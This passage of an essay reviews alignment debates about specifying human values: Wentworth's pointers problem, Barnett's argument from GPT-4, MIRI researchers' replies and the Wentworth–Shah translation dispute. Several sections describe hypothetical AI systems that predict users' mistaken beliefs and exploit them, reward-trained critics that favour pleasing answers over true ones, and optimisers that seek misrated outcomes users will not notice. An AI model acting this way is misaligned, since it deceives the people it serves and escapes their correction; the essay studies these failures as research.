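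Wentworth's post had asked which variables correspond to a person's concepts. Ngo thought that making an AI care about those variables was a different problem, which he proposed calling the *motivation problem*. Someone could talk to an alien about happiness until both agreed on what the word referred to, and the alien might still not care at all about human happiness. Ngo also worried that "pointer" would come to mean a whole alignment scheme. One alien might obey any command it understood, while others might need rewards, brain surgery or thousands of years of selective breeding. If a pointer had to be enough to make the alien act, it would be a sentence for the first alien and the whole breeding program for the last.

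Wentworth answered that in all four cases, whether people use commands, rewards or surgery, they have to make sure they select what they want and nothing else. He described the pointers problem as saying what one means well enough that someone *could* use the specification to get an AI to do it, assuming there is a way to make AIs follow specifications. This is close to Ngo's own division. The remaining dispute is whether an English sentence is a good enough specification. Wentworth thinks an AI could contain suitable variables without people knowing which ones they are, and that people need to know which ones they are, or have some other way to point to them, before they can build a training signal.

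Two other commenters raised doubts about the sentence itself. One pointed out that an AI might use the same words as the user to mean something different. Its concept of a fusion generator might be whatever achieves fusion most efficiently, while the user's includes safety precautions. The other distinguished two senses in which an AI could understand what someone means. The AI's concept could cover the same things in the world as the person's, or the AI could be very good at predicting how the person will behave in response to words and at using words to influence that behaviour. The commenter noted that the second kind of understanding might not lead to the first.

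Someone who joined the discussion after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023 thought the debate was out of date. In their view, if a person asks such a system to pass the butter, it works out that she means the butter on the table. It doesn't fetch other butter from further away, or turn the universe into computers to calculate its chances of success.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

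Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, developed this observation into an argument addressed to three people associated with MIRI: Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger. In reconstruction, it runs:

1. They used to say that it would be hard to specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
2. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers about which outcomes are good, and generally does what users intend instead of what they literally say.
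3. It gives these answers openly, so people could soon query a successor that also handles images and use its answers as the function.
4. Specifying human values is therefore easier than they said.

For Barnett, the difference between understanding human values and specifying them is legibility. An AI that merely understands what people value might lie about it or stay silent, while a specification is a function that people can consult. He says he isn't accusing anyone at MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

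For premise 1, Barnett cites Soares's remark that extracting preferences from a model of a human is no easy task, and a story by Yudkowsky in which someone wishes for his mother to get further from the centre of a burning building. A wish-granting device can do this in ways that kill or injure her. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite but long description would cover all the judgements a person would make about such outcomes. Barnett takes this to mean that the hard part is getting those ordinary judgements into the wish, and a language model seems to have most of them.

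A year later, Barnett stood by the argument but regretted his wording, and restated the main point. He thinks that around 2015 many people expected programmers to give a general AI a subtly wrong goal, which it would pursue to the letter. Current language models mostly don't fail in this way.

Barnett seems to be right about ordinary requests. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become this skilled with language so early. But a translation requires more than GPT-4 supplies. Barnett quotes an Arbital entry that describes the ideal as a function from a complete physical description of the universe to its value, which would be a universal concept. GPT-4 has a personal concept, because it rates a passage of text. If the text says that the friend in hiding is safe, GPT-4 will rate the outcome as good, just as the trusting operator did.

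If the model is given an accurate description instead, someone still has to choose which facts to include, and that choice can change the answer, as it can when someone briefs the shopper. The choice hardly matters for the burning building, because any fair description will mention that the mother is dead. But for printed apples, a description that stresses the printer may well get a different verdict from one that stresses the taste.

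### What MIRI's researchers replied

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. Its point was that getting anything into an AI's *preferences* is unreliable, and becomes harder and more dangerous the more complex the thing is, rather than that an AI would find complex wishes hard to predict. He said that getting the thing into the AI's model of the world is necessary but nowhere near sufficient. He compared progress on the world model to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help, although friction in the bearings was never the main obstacle.

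One reason to expect this difference is that reality corrects false beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct bad preferences. An AI that believes wax is edible will make wrong predictions about people who eat it, but an AI that prefers wax apples needn't be wrong about anything. A commenter objected that this is only contingently true. It does depend on the surroundings, since a shopper who checks her fruit will send the wax back, but she can correct the AI only for what she notices.

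Barnett and Soares also disagree about how much Barnett's evidence would prove even about specification. Soares put the task of picking something worth optimising for at under 20% of the whole problem, and was inclined to say that a solution that works only as well as a human isn't enough. Barnett, who had anticipated this reply, thinks a higher standard is unreasonable and inconsistent with the one implied in Yudkowsky's story, where the judgements are those of an ordinary person.

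Both positions can be right, because a function can be good enough for rating outcomes but not for optimising. A rating that is right about nearly all the outcomes people normally describe may still be badly wrong about a few strange ones, and a powerful search for the highest score will tend to find those. In reply to an analogy of Soares's, a commenter pointed out that modern image generators make convincing faces by producing typical examples, not by searching for the image that looks most like a face. Older programs that did maximise a score were a better match for Soares's worry. So an AI that searches hard for the best-rated outcome needs a much stricter standard of judgement than one that imitates sensible behaviour, which may get by with an ordinary standard.

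Wentworth and Rohin Shah had earlier disagreed about a similar question, whether a roughly correct translation between people's concepts and an AI's can be improved step by step. Shah suggested that a first translation which removes 95% of the problems gives people an AI that can help design a better translation, and that they can switch the AI off whenever something goes wrong. Wentworth compared this to using a 95% accurate dictionary to ask a Korean friend for help. Someone relying on the dictionary can't tell whether they have sent "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" or "What should I say if I want to convey this?" The two requests are almost the same, but the difference could be very important if an AI is answering.

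Wentworth also thought that most of the value lies in the rare cases. A translation that is 95% right might produce only 10% of the value, and an AI that limited might improve the translation to 96%, then 96.5%, without ever getting close to 100%. Shah proposed learning from whether the AI did what people wanted. Wentworth answered that people will seldom see the failures they most need to learn from. Shah's intuition was that progress wouldn't stall like this, though he said he had no good arguments for it. The popularity of language models since then shows that a translation can be very useful before it is perfect, which counts somewhat against Wentworth's 10%, but it is less informative about the rare cases.

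### Predicting, selecting and acting

"Language models understand what we mean" can stand for three separate claims. Suppose an AI is shopping for apples and finds some very good wax ones:

| Claim | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| It predicts her verdicts | It forecasts that she will take the wax for fruit |
| It selects what she meant | It concludes that wax doesn't satisfy her request |
| It acts on that | It buys real apples, even though she would never know |

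An AI could manage the first without the second, or the first two without the third. It could also manage the third without either of the others. For example, a machine that can only pick fruit from trees will bring real apples without any model of the shopper.

The evidence is strongest for prediction, and Barnett's 2023 examples already made a good case for it in everyday matters. But a perfect predictor of the person's verdicts also predicts her mistakes, so accurate prediction isn't evidence for "real apple" over the literal translation.

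*What Values May an AI Learn?* gives a reason to expect trouble with how an AI chooses actions. It describes a chatbot with a model that predicts users' replies and a separate *critic* that scores each possible answer before the chatbot gives it. Training adjusts the critic to predict users' ratings. The critic could learn to favour answers that match what the model represents as true, or answers that match what the model predicts *the user* believes. The two rules are about equally simple, but the second also predicts users' mistakes, so training favours it for the same reason it favours the human simulator when people mislabel cases in the SmartVault. In the same way, training favours "what she will like" over "what she would want if she knew all the consequences".

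In this example the AI has the right concept available, but training attaches its goals to a different one. Yudkowsky's distinction between the model and the preferences covers this case. The essay advises caution about the details, because a real critic might learn something much messier. The critic also starts from nothing, whereas today's language models start from human text and human ways of reasoning, which is probably a large part of why they are mostly nice. The essay considers it unclear how long this will last as developers rely more on training by reward.

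The claim about selection in unfamiliar cases matters most for choosing a translation, and it is the hardest to assess. In a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, models switched back and forth between "is true" and "sounds true" during training, which suggests that selection may be unreliable when two readings fit the same examples. But the study used examples to convey the task, and a plain request for the truth may work better. Models' success at understanding everyday requests is also weak evidence about unfamiliar cases, because the reasonable translations nearly all agree in everyday cases.

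Researchers still treat the matter as open. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists the fragility of human values and the difficulty of specifying them as a problem, and links 24 research agendas to it, compared with six for keeping an AI willing to accept correction. Zarncke's *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (August 2026) also lists value learning. He says it needs evidence that identifies a stable set of intended values, and not just compliance with training.

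Zarncke separates this from "value referents", meaning who or what values apply to and whether the answer still holds when an AI changes how it represents the world. He found little evidence of work on value referents, but warns that the gap may reflect differences in terminology or errors in his own classification, so it is only a weak sign of neglect. He also lists "grounding drift", in which an AI's concepts gradually stop matching the things people care about without any check detecting it. This failure of correspondence could happen even if the AI's designers had chosen a good translation.

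A direct test of selection would need cases that a model hadn't met in training, and in which people's first reactions differ from what they conclude after learning the facts. One could ask a model how it interprets a request that involves printed apples, let the people who made the request taste the apples and question the printer's designer, and then compare the model's interpretation with their conclusions. A good score would show that the model can anticipate considered judgements as well as quick ones. But the tester would have to decide which facts people heard and how long they thought. If people were still conflicted at the end, there would be no right answer for the model to select, and the best response would be to ask them before buying.
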